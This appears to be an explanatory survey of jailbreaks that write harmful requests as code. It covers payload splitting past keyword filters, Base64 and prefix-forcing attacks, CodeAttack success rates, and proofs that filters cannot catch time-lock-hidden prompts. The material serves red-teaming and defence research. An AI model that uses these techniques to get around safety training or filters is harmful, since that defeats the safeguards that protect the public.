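# Programming-logic manipulation: how requests written as code get past the safety training of language models

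## What programming-logic manipulation is

Programming-logic manipulation is a way to get a language model to produce content that it would refuse to produce if asked in plain words. The requester writes some or all of the request as code, or as a short list of steps for the model to carry out, and relies on the model's skill with code to recover the meaning. This technique is one family of jailbreaks, which are inputs, or series of inputs, that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Other families use role play or strings of near-nonsense found by computer search.

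Computer scientists published a description of the technique in February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. It depends on a skill that developers deliberately train into their models and that a large share of their customers want, so developers cannot simply remove it.

### How developers make and guard a chat model

A chat model starts out as a program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through it, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and code for every stage. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories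 and other sources. The code came from a filtered collection of projects on GitHub, where many programmers keep their work. A shorter stage then used 100 billion tokens of material chosen to improve the models' coding, mathematics and general knowledge.

Code is a minority of such a model's training data, but still a large amount of text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares several open training mixtures and reports that code makes up 12.0% of the SmolLM3 mixture and 6.1% of the Marin mixture. At Marin's share, a training run as long as Olmo 3's would include about 360 billion tokens of code. Most commercial developers do not publish their mixtures.

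A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions and may well follow one with more questions. In instruction training, developers teach it to respond to requests. They fine-tune it on requests paired with good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and a scoring method rewards the good ones. Ettinger and colleagues used all three steps to train skills including coding and instruction following. Their model was therefore trained on code at least twice, first to predict it as text and later to do coding tasks well.

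Safety training is the part of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It mostly uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes as ways to curb undesirable outputs after pretraining. These stages use much less data than pretraining. In NIST's sketch of a typical pipeline, which follows OpenAI's InstructGPT, the raw internet text is plentiful but low in quality, while the example answers people write for fine-tuning are few but good. A model therefore learns most of its abilities from a very large body of data and learns to refuse from a much smaller one.

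Many providers add filters, which are separate programs or models that can block inputs or outputs. An input filter checks the user's message before the chat model processes it, and an output filter checks the response before the user gets it. Some filters look for keywords, while others are language models that classify text as harmful or harmless. NIST recommends filters as a supplementary layer but warns that they are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

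A harmful request may have to get past an input filter, the model's tendency to refuse, and an output filter, in that order. Programming-logic manipulation can work against any of the three, but an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next.

### Red-team tests and attack success rates

Most of what is known about jailbreaks comes from red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testers usually start with a list of harmful requests in plain words. They apply a jailbreak to each request, send the result to the model and decide whether the response fulfills the original request. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the jailbreak produces a response judged harmful.

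Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts of such a test formally. For one attempt per request, their notation gives

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the i-th harmful request in plain words, τ is the jailbreak (a rule that turns one prompt into another), L is the model under test and n is the number of requests. J is the judge. It returns 1 if the response counts as a success and 0 if it does not. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

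The formula shows that the judge compares the response with the original request, not the disguised one. The comparison is difficult when the request is written as code, because the model may respond with a program, a table or a half-filled template, and the judge has to decide whether that counts as an answer. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will report a higher success rate than one that counts only useful responses.

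The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Some studies send each request once, while others send it many times and score only the most successful response. Suppose that a single attempt works 5% of the time and that attempts are independent. A study that makes one attempt per request will report a success rate of about 5%. A study that makes twenty, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report about 64% for the same attack on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this sort of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

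They say attacks or models should be ranked by their rates only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the judge and the list of requests measure those quantities well. A difference between two rates within one study, where the requests, the model and the judge stay the same, is therefore much more informative than a difference between rates from separate studies. If the rate is 90% in one paper and 40% in another, the first paper may only have used a more lenient judge.

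### The name and its boundaries

The term "programming-logic manipulation" comes from *LLM Red Teaming*, an April 2024 article by the security firm Adversa AI. The article divides methods of attacking language models into three approaches. The firm thought this division would apply to most of these models' weaknesses, and used jailbreaks as its example.

Adversa's first approach, "linguistic logic manipulation", uses wording and psychological tricks. The firm likens it to social engineering, in which hackers deceive people rather than break into software. The standard example is asking the model to play a character to whom the rules do not apply. "Programming logic manipulation" borrows from application security, which deals with flaws in software, and relies on "the model's ability to understand programming languages and follow simple algorithms". The article's examples are splitting a forbidden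 phrase into pieces for the model to rejoin, and "code translation", which requires the model to express its answer in a form such as a database query. The remaining approach, "AI logic manipulation", exploits the way a model represents text as numbers. A string can look like gibberish to a person and still be close to a forbidden word in the model's internal representation. Researchers had earlier found altered images that fool image classifiers in much the same way.

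Adversa AI tried one example of each approach, and one combination of them, on seven chatbots, with mixed results. Its *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) repeats the definition almost word for word in a test of newer models.

This classification is more a tester's checklist than a theory. It sorts attacks by the kind of expertise they borrow, which helps testers cover a wide range, but other classifications divide them differently. NIST has no class for programming logic. It sorts hand-made jailbreaks by the weakness in training that they exploit, and it puts the splitting of sensitive words under "word transformation", along with Pig Latin and synonym swapping. There is some case for this, since rejoining two halves of a word takes hardly any knowledge of programming, whereas following a request through functions, lists and conditions takes quite a lot. Requests that the model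 must parse or execute as code clearly belong to the family, but the boundary with ciphers and word games is unclear.

Programming-logic manipulation is defined by the form of a request, not its subject. Asking for a computer virus in ordinary English doesn't count, and if the model complies, its safety training has failed on a plain question. Asking for a defamatory letter does count if the request is written as a programming exercise, even though the letter contains no code. Some requests involve code in both form and subject, such as a request for malicious software written as a program to complete. If a test changes form and subject together, its results can't be attributed to either one alone. How often a model refuses to write malware also doesn't predict how it will handle other kinds of harmful requests written as code.

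Programming-logic manipulation also differs from prompt injection, in which instructions reach the model through data from outside. For instance, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. The attacker is whoever wrote the page and the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison recalls that he coined "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. He named it by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website mistakes a visitor's input for a database command. He considers jailbreaking a different issue, and had already published a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024).

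However, sources still use these terms differently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used references classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection: the list of top risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI from MITRE, a US research organisation. NIST takes a middle position. It defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, and distinguishes direct prompt injection, where that user tries to override the application's instructions, from indirect prompt injection, which comes from a third party.

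Willison's distinction is more useful here because the two problems have different remedies. If a developer could keep outside data strictly separate from instructions, the assistant would no longer follow the instructions in the example's web page. This would not hinder a user who types a harmful request as a program, since those instructions come from the person entitled to give them.

### Four program-like abilities

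The academic statement of the idea is nearly fourteen months older than Adversa's name for it. In February 2023 Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, observed that as language models get better at following instructions they come to resemble ordinary computer programs. They listed four abilities that together open the door to classic attacks from computer security:

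- joining strings, where a string is any run of characters and joining puts one after another;
- assigning variables, which means storing a piece of text under a short name and using it later by that name;
- following steps in order;
- branching, or doing one thing if a condition holds and something else if it does not.

They showed the first three with a harmless request. They gave ChatGPT two named strings, one containing an instruction to write a Twitter thread and the other containing the topic, inflation. They then told it to write out the joined string and answer it. ChatGPT wrote out the full request and then wrote the thread. For branching, they had the model check whether a string contained the word "eggs" and choose between two requests based on the result.

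Kang and colleagues call these abilities "gadgets", a term from return-oriented programming. In that attack, an intruder who has gained some control over a running program chains together short fragments of instructions already in the computer's memory, instead of bringing in his own code. Each fragment is there for a legitimate reason. The abilities on the list have legitimate uses too. A model needs to join strings and follow steps to fill in a form letter or tidy a spreadsheet, so no single ability looks suspicious to a defender. The comparison is imperfect because a processor executes an instruction exactly, while a language model only predicts what the result would look like. The model can join the strings incorrectly or refuse halfway through.

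The researchers used these observations to build three kinds of attack, which got past OpenAI's safeguards of the time in most of their test scenarios. Only payload splitting uses the four abilities directly. Another attack disguises sensitive words with misspellings. The third, which they call virtualization, sets up a fictional scene over several messages, and Adversa would presumably count it as linguistic. The paper therefore covers a somewhat wider set of attacks than programming-logic manipulation.

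A simple example shows how payload splitting works. Suppose a chatbot has an input filter that blocks every message containing the word "inflation", although the model behind it would answer questions on the topic. The filter blocks "Explain in two sentences what causes inflation". To get past it, the user cuts the sentence in the middle of the word, gives each part a name, and asks the model to join the parts and answer the result. Kang and colleagues' own demonstration kept the word whole, so this filter would have stopped it.

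| Part of the message | What the filter reads | What the model computes |
|---|---|---|
| a = "Explain in two sentences what causes infla" | No blocked word | Text stored under the name a |
| b = "tion" | No blocked word | Text stored under the name b |
| Join a and b, then answer the result | No blocked word | "Explain in two sentences what causes inflation", followed by an answer |

The filter applied its rule correctly, because the word "inflation" does not occur anywhere in the message. The word is formed only when something carries out the instruction to join its parts, which the filter does not do because it just compares characters.

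The filter could join any strings it finds before it looks for the word, which would catch this example but miss one that built the word another way. Alternatively, the provider could check the model's output against the same word list. That would probably work here, since an explanation of inflation is likely to contain the word.

The toy example explains only why a keyword filter fails. Safety training acts inside the model, and the model itself joins the pieces of the request. In the demonstration with the Twitter thread, ChatGPT wrote out the complete request in plain English before answering it. If the request had been harmful, the model's own output would have contained all the words that normally lead to a refusal, so the disguise alone cannot explain why a model would comply.

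## Theories of why code gets past safety training

A model sometimes answers a harmful request that it has just written out in plain English, even though it has processed the same words as a model that received the request directly. One possible explanation is that safety training never covered requests in this form. Another is that a different part of training pushes the model to finish the task. There is also an argument from the theory of computation that no filter can fully predict what a program-like request will lead a model to do.

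### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. This gap can arise because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model that learned to read an unusual form of input in pretraining may also follow instructions written in that form. If its tendency to refuse does not carry over as well, it will respond as though it had no safety training.

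If this explanation is correct, an attack should work on models that can read the form in which the request is written and fail on models that cannot. It should also stop working once developers add enough harmful requests in that form to the safety training.

The main example Wei and his co-authors give is Base64, a standard way to write computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, which email programs use for attachments. They took 32 harmful requests adapted from red-team tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, sent them to three models and labelled the responses by hand. They counted any response on the topic of the original request as harmful, even if it was inaccurate. The results followed the pattern that the explanation predicts. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 1 of the 32 requests in plain words, and to 11 when the request was in Base64 and the model was told to answer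 in Base64. The figures for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 were 0 and 12. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only 1 harmful response to the Base64 version, and 29 of its responses were too confused to classify.

Code is a harder case for the theory than Base64, because developers train their models on so much of it. The theory therefore needs the narrower premise that safety training contains few harmful requests written as code, while instruction training contains many harmless ones. That is plausible, since people who write examples of harmful requests mostly write them in ordinary language. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their safety data, and Wei and colleagues concede that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. The theory becomes circular if the only evidence that safety training missed a form of request is that attacks in that form succeed. Researchers later tried to test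 the theory directly for code, using a method called CodeAttack.

The best objection comes from the Base64 experiment's own controls. When the request was in Base64 but the answer was to be in plain English, GPT-4 gave only 3 harmful responses and refused 28 times, while Claude gave none and refused 31 times. Refusal had carried over to the unfamiliar form in most cases. When the request was in plain English and the answer was to be in Base64, GPT-4 gave 2 harmful responses and Claude gave 1. Wei and colleagues conclude that the encoded request matters more than the encoded answer, but differences of one response per model, in opposite directions, hardly support that. Encoding both the request and the answer produced many more harmful responses than encoding either one alone.

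They suggest that what a model has already written in its answer affects whether it then refuses. If so, a few words of plain language, in the prompt or in the model's own output, may often be enough to trigger a refusal. Mismatched generalization would then be a good explanation for attacks in which the plain words never appear, but a poor one for payload splitting of the kind Kang and colleagues demonstrated, where the model writes out the whole request before it answers.

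### Competing objectives

A model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse usually agree. When they conflict, the model has competing objectives. Wei and colleagues argue that an attacker can create this conflict on purpose by writing a prompt in which a refusal would break an instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text.

They built two simple attacks on this principle. One asks the model to begin its response by agreeing enthusiastically. The instruction looks harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. After that opening, a refusal is unlikely. The other attack sets style rules that exclude the usual phrases of a refusal.

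Each attack had a control with the same structure but different content. GPT-4 gave 7 harmful responses out of 32 when asked for the enthusiastic opening and 2 when asked for a neutral greeting. It gave 8 under the rules against refusal phrases and none when those rules were reversed. The controls were about as long and complicated as the attacks, so length and complexity cannot explain the differences. This evidence is cleaner than the evidence for mismatched generalization, although the numbers are small and the enthusiastic opening had no effect on Claude.

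Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. They point to OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning stage used an objective that can be simplified to

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward is a score for the response, learned from human preferences, and β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. Only the reward trains the model to refuse. The other terms keep the model close to what it had already learned, so that it doesn't start writing strange text that scores well. The training therefore includes a trade-off between refusing and writing likely text, and a larger model trained on the same objective would have the same trade-off.

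Competing objectives could also explain why code gets past safety training. In public repositories, the opening line of a function is followed by the rest of the function, and a half-written list by more items, but hardly ever by an apology. Both pretraining and instruction following would therefore favor answering a request to complete such a fragment. Wei and colleagues did not test this. Their closest result comes from an attack that used examples in JSON, a data format that programmers use. It drew harmful responses to 17 of 32 requests from GPT-4 and none from Claude. This result could fit either theory, because they list unusual output formats such as JSON under mismatched generalization but also treat instructions about style as a source of competing objectives, and one of their style attacks asks for JSON.

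The main problem with the competing-objectives theory is that it fits any outcome. Researchers can explain an answer by saying that the instruction had a stronger influence than the safety training, and a refusal by saying the reverse. To predict the result, they would need to measure the strength of each influence separately, which is one reason to look for evidence inside models.

The two explanations lead to different advice. Developers can add examples of a form that safety training has missed, but if the trouble is a conflict, examples will help only until someone finds a stronger instruction. There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. It refused every role-play attack in the study, though it also refused a harmless request put in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks worked. The most effective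 attack combined devices from both theories and got harmful responses from GPT-4 to 30 of the requests and from Claude to 26. Its success shows that the devices reinforce each other, but not how much each theory explains.

### Two later refinements

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) restate both explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, in terms of training data. They score each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and again for harmfulness. Clear instructions for something dangerous can score high on both. They place competing objectives where helpful and harmful responses overlap in the alignment data, by which they mean the ranked examples that developers use to teach preferences. They place mismatched generalization in the part of the pretraining text that the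 alignment data doesn't cover.

They add a region to Wei and colleagues' account, where the alignment data includes some harmful examples but too few. The model may then refuse the familiar version of a request but answer a slightly altered one, which they call a lack of robustness.

The addition helps in thinking about what happens after developers respond to an attack. If they add a few hundred harmful requests written in Python to the safety training, the training covers the form only thinly, and a request in another programming language or with a different layout might still work. However, the map contains no measurements. Peláez-González and colleagues sort published attacks into regions by judgement and do not estimate how many examples would make a region safe. Outsiders cannot check where an attack belongs without the alignment data.

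Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested whether familiar jailbreak techniques work better in combination. They started from recent claims that reinforcement learning gives a model no new abilities and only changes how often it uses the ones it has. If so, safety training makes refusal more likely but leaves the ability to produce harmful text intact. The studies behind these claims dealt with reasoning, so applying them to refusal is an assumption. Shida and colleagues predicted that combinations would work better because safety training would have covered each technique but not the many ways to combine them.

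The experiment tested 70 requests in seven categories of harm on gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The prompts combined a side-by-side comparison of good and bad answers, an expert role for the model, and a demand that the model rate its own response. The comparison alone succeeded in one category. Adding the self-rating raised the number to five, and adding the expert role as well did not change it.

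Shida and colleagues report these results as attack success rates of 14.3% and 71.4%, which are exactly one seventh and five sevenths, so the comparison rests on seven categories, not 70 independent requests. They published a separate result for only one of the techniques, so the claim that each is weak alone is mostly untested. They attribute the result to the extra tasks overloading the model and leaving it too little capacity to reason about safety. But they did not measure capacity, and competing objectives would predict much the same outcome, because an expert role also gives the model a reason to help. None of the techniques put the request itself in the form of a program. The study therefore offers weak support for mismatched generalization and little evidence about code.

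### The argument from computation

Kang and colleagues also argue that input filters are limited in principle. Their argument rests on the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. Kang and colleagues infer that the only general way to find out what a complex program does is to run it. They suggest that, because language models can act on program-like prompts, input filtering is limited in the attacks it can stop "without first running the LLM".

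The halting problem is undecidable because a program may run forever and use unlimited memory. A language model, however, performs a bounded amount of calculation for each token, and the provider sets a maximum length for the response. A filter can therefore determine what the model will do with a prompt by running the model on it, with the same random choices, and inspecting the result. This process always ends, so the problem is decidable.

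The remaining argument concerns how much computation a filter needs. The bounded halting problem, deciding whether a program stops within t steps, is solvable but in general takes close to t steps of work. By analogy, a filter may need about as much computation as the model it protects, which would make filtering computationally demanding but not impossible.

Undecidability rules out a filter that judges every prompt correctly, but not one that blocks every prompt it cannot clear. Such a filter would reject many legitimate requests from programmers. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases, and a prompt that joins two strings is easy to analyse.

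In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic censorship, which judges a text by its meaning, from syntactic censorship, which looks for patterns such as banned words. Their first result applies Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly sort all programs into permitted and forbidden according to their behaviour. They acknowledge, however, that the result "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have bounded inputs, outputs and memory.

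Their other theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It needs two assumptions:

- the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output if the user explains how;
- a transformed text is as impermissible as the original, provided that the user can reverse the transformation.

Moving each letter three places along the alphabet turns "bread" into "euhdg". If the user knows this code, a provider that forbids bread recipes must also forbid recipes written in it. Glukhov and his co-authors conclude that a provider who does not know which transformations the user can reverse must permit every output or none. Their proof pairs each text in a set of permitted texts with one in an equally large set of forbidden texts. This pairing is itself a reversible transformation, so the user might be able to decode any permitted text into a forbidden one.

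The proof is valid, but the matching is an odd sort of code, because a user who has a table pairing harmless sentences with forbidden manuals already has the manuals. Glukhov and colleagues note that a realistic attacker would use something more general, such as encryption. The theorem also covers only filters that judge the output alone. If the user explains the code in the prompt, a filter that can read the prompt may be able to reverse it. Glukhov and colleagues don't prove an equivalent impossibility result for input filters, and rely instead on the argument from undecidability.

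In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a method of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. This holds even if the filter's builders can query the model as often as they like while training the filter, provided that the filter does not have full access to the model's internals when in use. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers.

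Their puzzle uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by n:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q and p and q are prime

Take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring r ten times modulo n gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by dividing 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computing 2^4 = 16. When the primes p and q are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to take the shortcut without knowing them, and the squarings have to be done one after another.

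The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful instruction. The puzzle and the encrypted text look like random bits. The attacker gives these bits to a program that writes innocent prompts, which uses them in place of truly random bits to choose between words. The resulting prompt reads like any other the program writes. Ball and her co-authors construct a model that recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the instruction.

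They prove variants for stronger filters and for outputs. In the table, "polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, on programs | Unbounded memory and running time; the provider judges programs by their behaviour | No filter sorts every program correctly |
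| Glukhov and colleagues, on outputs | The model can apply any reversible code; coded text counts as forbidden if the user can decode it; the provider does not know the user's codes | The provider must permit all outputs or none |
| Ball and colleagues, on prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist; a specially constructed model; a filter much faster than the model | The filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones |
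| Ball and colleagues, on prompts with keys | A specially constructed model that shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key; standard cryptography | No polynomial-time filter can tell them apart |
| Ball and colleagues, on outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist; a specially constructed model and measure of harm | No efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if it runs longer than the model |

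Ball and colleagues concede that the constructed model behaves in a contrived way. The theorem shows that such a model can exist but doesn't show that any chatbot is one. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. The warning is fair, but it includes no estimate of how likely this weakness is to do the same.

Their result on outputs is further from practice. The hidden puzzle takes so long to solve that an ordinary user looking for instructions could not read the harmful content either. The harm would have to come from acting on the output, as with a business plan that has bad effects nobody could foresee.

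The theorem on prompts also does not rule out a filter as slow as the model, and the analysis of Kang and colleagues' argument led to the same conclusion. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with a trustworthy filter that strong could use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection may be too strong, because a filter only has to return a verdict, and a system of a given size may be easier to make reliable at that than at everything a general assistant does.

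The argument from computation gives good reason to expect that filters placed in front of a model will miss some requests if they use little compute. It doesn't explain why safety training fails, because the model itself does run the program-like request and could still refuse once it has worked out the meaning.

### How reliably models follow algorithms

Kang and colleagues' comparison with computer programs assumes that a model carries out instructions faithfully. The formal constructions require it to do so over very long calculations. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested how well models do this.

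Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogicIF*, took solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and replaced every meaningful name with a generic one. A language model then turned each program into step-by-step instructions in ordinary English. The resulting test, LogicIFEval, has 426 sets of instructions, averaging 662 words each. The model being tested gets the instructions and input data, and must work through the steps in text without writing code or using tools. It must report the final result and certain running totals, such as how many times it repeated a loop. The totals help to catch a model that reaches the right answer by another method.

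GPT-5, the strongest of the 21 models tested, followed 85% of the instructions correctly, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Scores fell as the logic became more complex, from 91% on the easy instructions to 74% on the hard ones for GPT-5, and from 39% to 5% for GPT-4o. Reasoning before answering raised scores considerably, from 44% to 70% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Common errors were misunderstanding an instruction, running a loop the wrong number of times and tracking a value incorrectly. Models seldom left out a step or put steps in the wrong order.

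A model passes an instruction only if it gets every test case right, and each instruction has about seven. A model that got 90% of test cases right would pass only about 48% of the instructions if its errors were independent. A model can therefore score low and still have some ability to follow procedures. But the scores do show that in 2025 most models were far from executing long procedures exactly, and that models behave less like computers as the program gets longer.

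In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model relies on the words around the logic when it works out what a piece of code does. They used 1,279 questions, most of which give the model a short Python program and an input and ask for the output. They then altered the programs without changing what the code computes. Suppose a function reverses a list, and someone adds a comment describing it as a sorting function. For the input 3, 1, 2, the right output is still 2, 1, 3, but a model that relies on the comment will answer 1, 2, 3.

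When 17 models answered directly, misleading comments lowered their accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points. The drop was almost as large for misleading messages in print statements, 11 points for a plausible but false hint about the result, and 4.6 points for replacing meaningful names with generic ones. Rewriting the conditions in an equivalent but more roundabout way lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Telling three strong models to ignore the comments made almost no difference when they answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

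So a model reads code partly as an interpreter would and partly as a person skimming it might, taking names and comments as evidence of what the code is for. This counts against the idea that the model is a rigid executor, but it suggests another way a harmful request written as code could succeed. If harmless-looking names and comments can mislead a model about what a program computes, they might also mislead it about the purpose of a request. Lam and colleagues measured only whether models predicted inputs and outputs correctly, so this remains a conjecture.

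A model's errors in executing code do not protect it much against simple attacks. Joining two strings is far easier than anything in LogicIFEval, and a harmful answer can be useful without exactly matching a reference result. Errors matter more for elaborate attacks. A more complicated disguise is harder for a filter to undo, but the model is also more likely to misinterpret it.

### Whether greater ability raises or lowers vulnerability

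A disguised request succeeds only if the model can read it and then does not refuse. As a rough formula,

P(success) = P(the model reads the request) × P(it does not refuse, given that it reads it)

More capable models can read more disguised requests, but whether they also answer a larger share of the requests they read depends on their safety training. Vulnerability can therefore rise and then fall as models become more capable. In an invented example, a weak model reads 10% of disguised requests and answers 80% of those, so the attack succeeds 8% of the time. A stronger model reads 95% and answers 40% of those, which raises the success rate to 38%. If a still stronger model reads 99% but answers only 3% of those, the rate falls to about 3%.

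The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fit the rising part of this curve for Base64 requests but not for the most effective role-play attack. Harmful responses to Base64 requests rose from 1 in 32 to 11 in 32 because the newer model could read them. Both models could read the role-play attack, and harmful responses to it fell from 31 to 24. Wei and colleagues also found that an automated form of payload splitting failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Kang and colleagues had made a simpler form work on ChatGPT when ChatGPT ran on a model from the same family. The ability an attack requires seems to vary even within one technique.

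Wei and colleagues conclude from this that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. They also argue that making models larger will not fix the problem by itself, because each new skill adds another form of input that safety training has to cover.

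Attackers can exploit a model's ability to follow procedures exactly, but developers are unlikely to hold that ability back for safety, because training it can also make the model a better assistant. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 27,324 sets of instructions like those in their benchmark. Its score on the benchmark rose by 16.7 points and its score on a test of logic puzzles by 31.4 points, with smaller gains in coding and mathematics.

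Better understanding of code can also help a model refuse, because the model has to recognise a disguised request before it can refuse it. In CodeCrash, larger and newer models mostly resisted misleading text better than their predecessors did. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost only about 3 points to misleading comments. But on the more realistic set of programs, OpenAI's o3-mini lost 20 points to false hints when it reasoned briefly and 28 when it reasoned at length. QwQ-32B mostly coped with the hints, but on 4 of 479 questions it repeated its reasoning for more than 32,000 tokens.

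Comparing generations of models cannot isolate the effect of ability, because developers change ability and safety training together. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so the two models in the Base64 comparison differed in both respects. A better experiment would be to take an open model that has finished its safety training, teach it to read one new form of input using only harmless examples, and measure how often it refuses harmful requests in that form. If the theory of mismatched generalization is correct, the model should answer many of them.

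## Experiments that put the same request in prose and in code

The simplest way to test whether form matters is to send a model the same harmful request in prose and in code, then compare the responses. If the model refuses the prose and answers the code, something in the rewriting must have caused the difference. But rewriting usually changes several things at once. The code version tends to be longer, may ask for another kind of output, and often supplies a reason for the task. The experiments differ in how many of these changes they control and in their criteria for a harmful response.

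### Split requests in 2023

Kang and colleagues made an early comparison with 25 scenarios, five for each of five kinds of misuse. They sent each scenario to OpenAI's system as a plain request and then with each of their three attacks. An attempt succeeded if it triggered none of OpenAI's three safeguards: the input filter, the output filter, and the model's training to give useless responses to malicious requests. Their published percentages convert to the following counts for plain requests and for requests split into pieces.

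| Kind of misuse | Plain requests that got through | Split requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Phishing | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Scams | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fake praise for products | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 13 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

OpenAI's safeguards blocked only 12 of the 25 scenarios in plain English. Kang and colleagues report a 92% success rate for split requests, which corresponds to 11 of those 12, since they exclude the 13 scenarios that needed no attack. They are right to exclude them, because a rate of 24 in 25 would include 13 scenarios in which requests in plain English also succeeded. But if the 12 scenarios were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to nearly 100% because there are so few. They were also quite alike, since ten concerned hate speech or conspiracy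 theories and the researchers used one template for all the scenarios of each kind.

The comparison also favoured the attacks, because the researchers took up to nine attempts to write each attack prompt, and the split prompts put the request in a short piece of fiction as well as cutting it up. Splitting was the least successful of the three attacks. Misspelled words got all 12 blocked scenarios through, and so did a fictional scene told over several messages. Since typing errors worked at least as well as programming, the result is better evidence that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak than that code is especially effective. OpenAI later blocked many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked.

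### CodeAttack

In a larger experiment, *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) turned each harmful request into a half-finished program for the model to complete. The program stores the request as data and has a place for the answer. They wrote three versions, which differ in how far the stored request departs from an ordinary sentence. They tested these on eight models with the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a widely used collection, and made one attempt per request. GPT-4 graded the responses, and in a check its grades matched the majority vote of human graders 95% of the time.

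| Model | Closest to prose | Intermediate | Furthest from prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Code Llama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

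The paper's main claim is that CodeAttack gets past the safeguards of every model more than 80% of the time, counting only the most successful of the three versions for each model. No single version exceeded 80% on all eight models, and the one furthest from prose succeeded only 54% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

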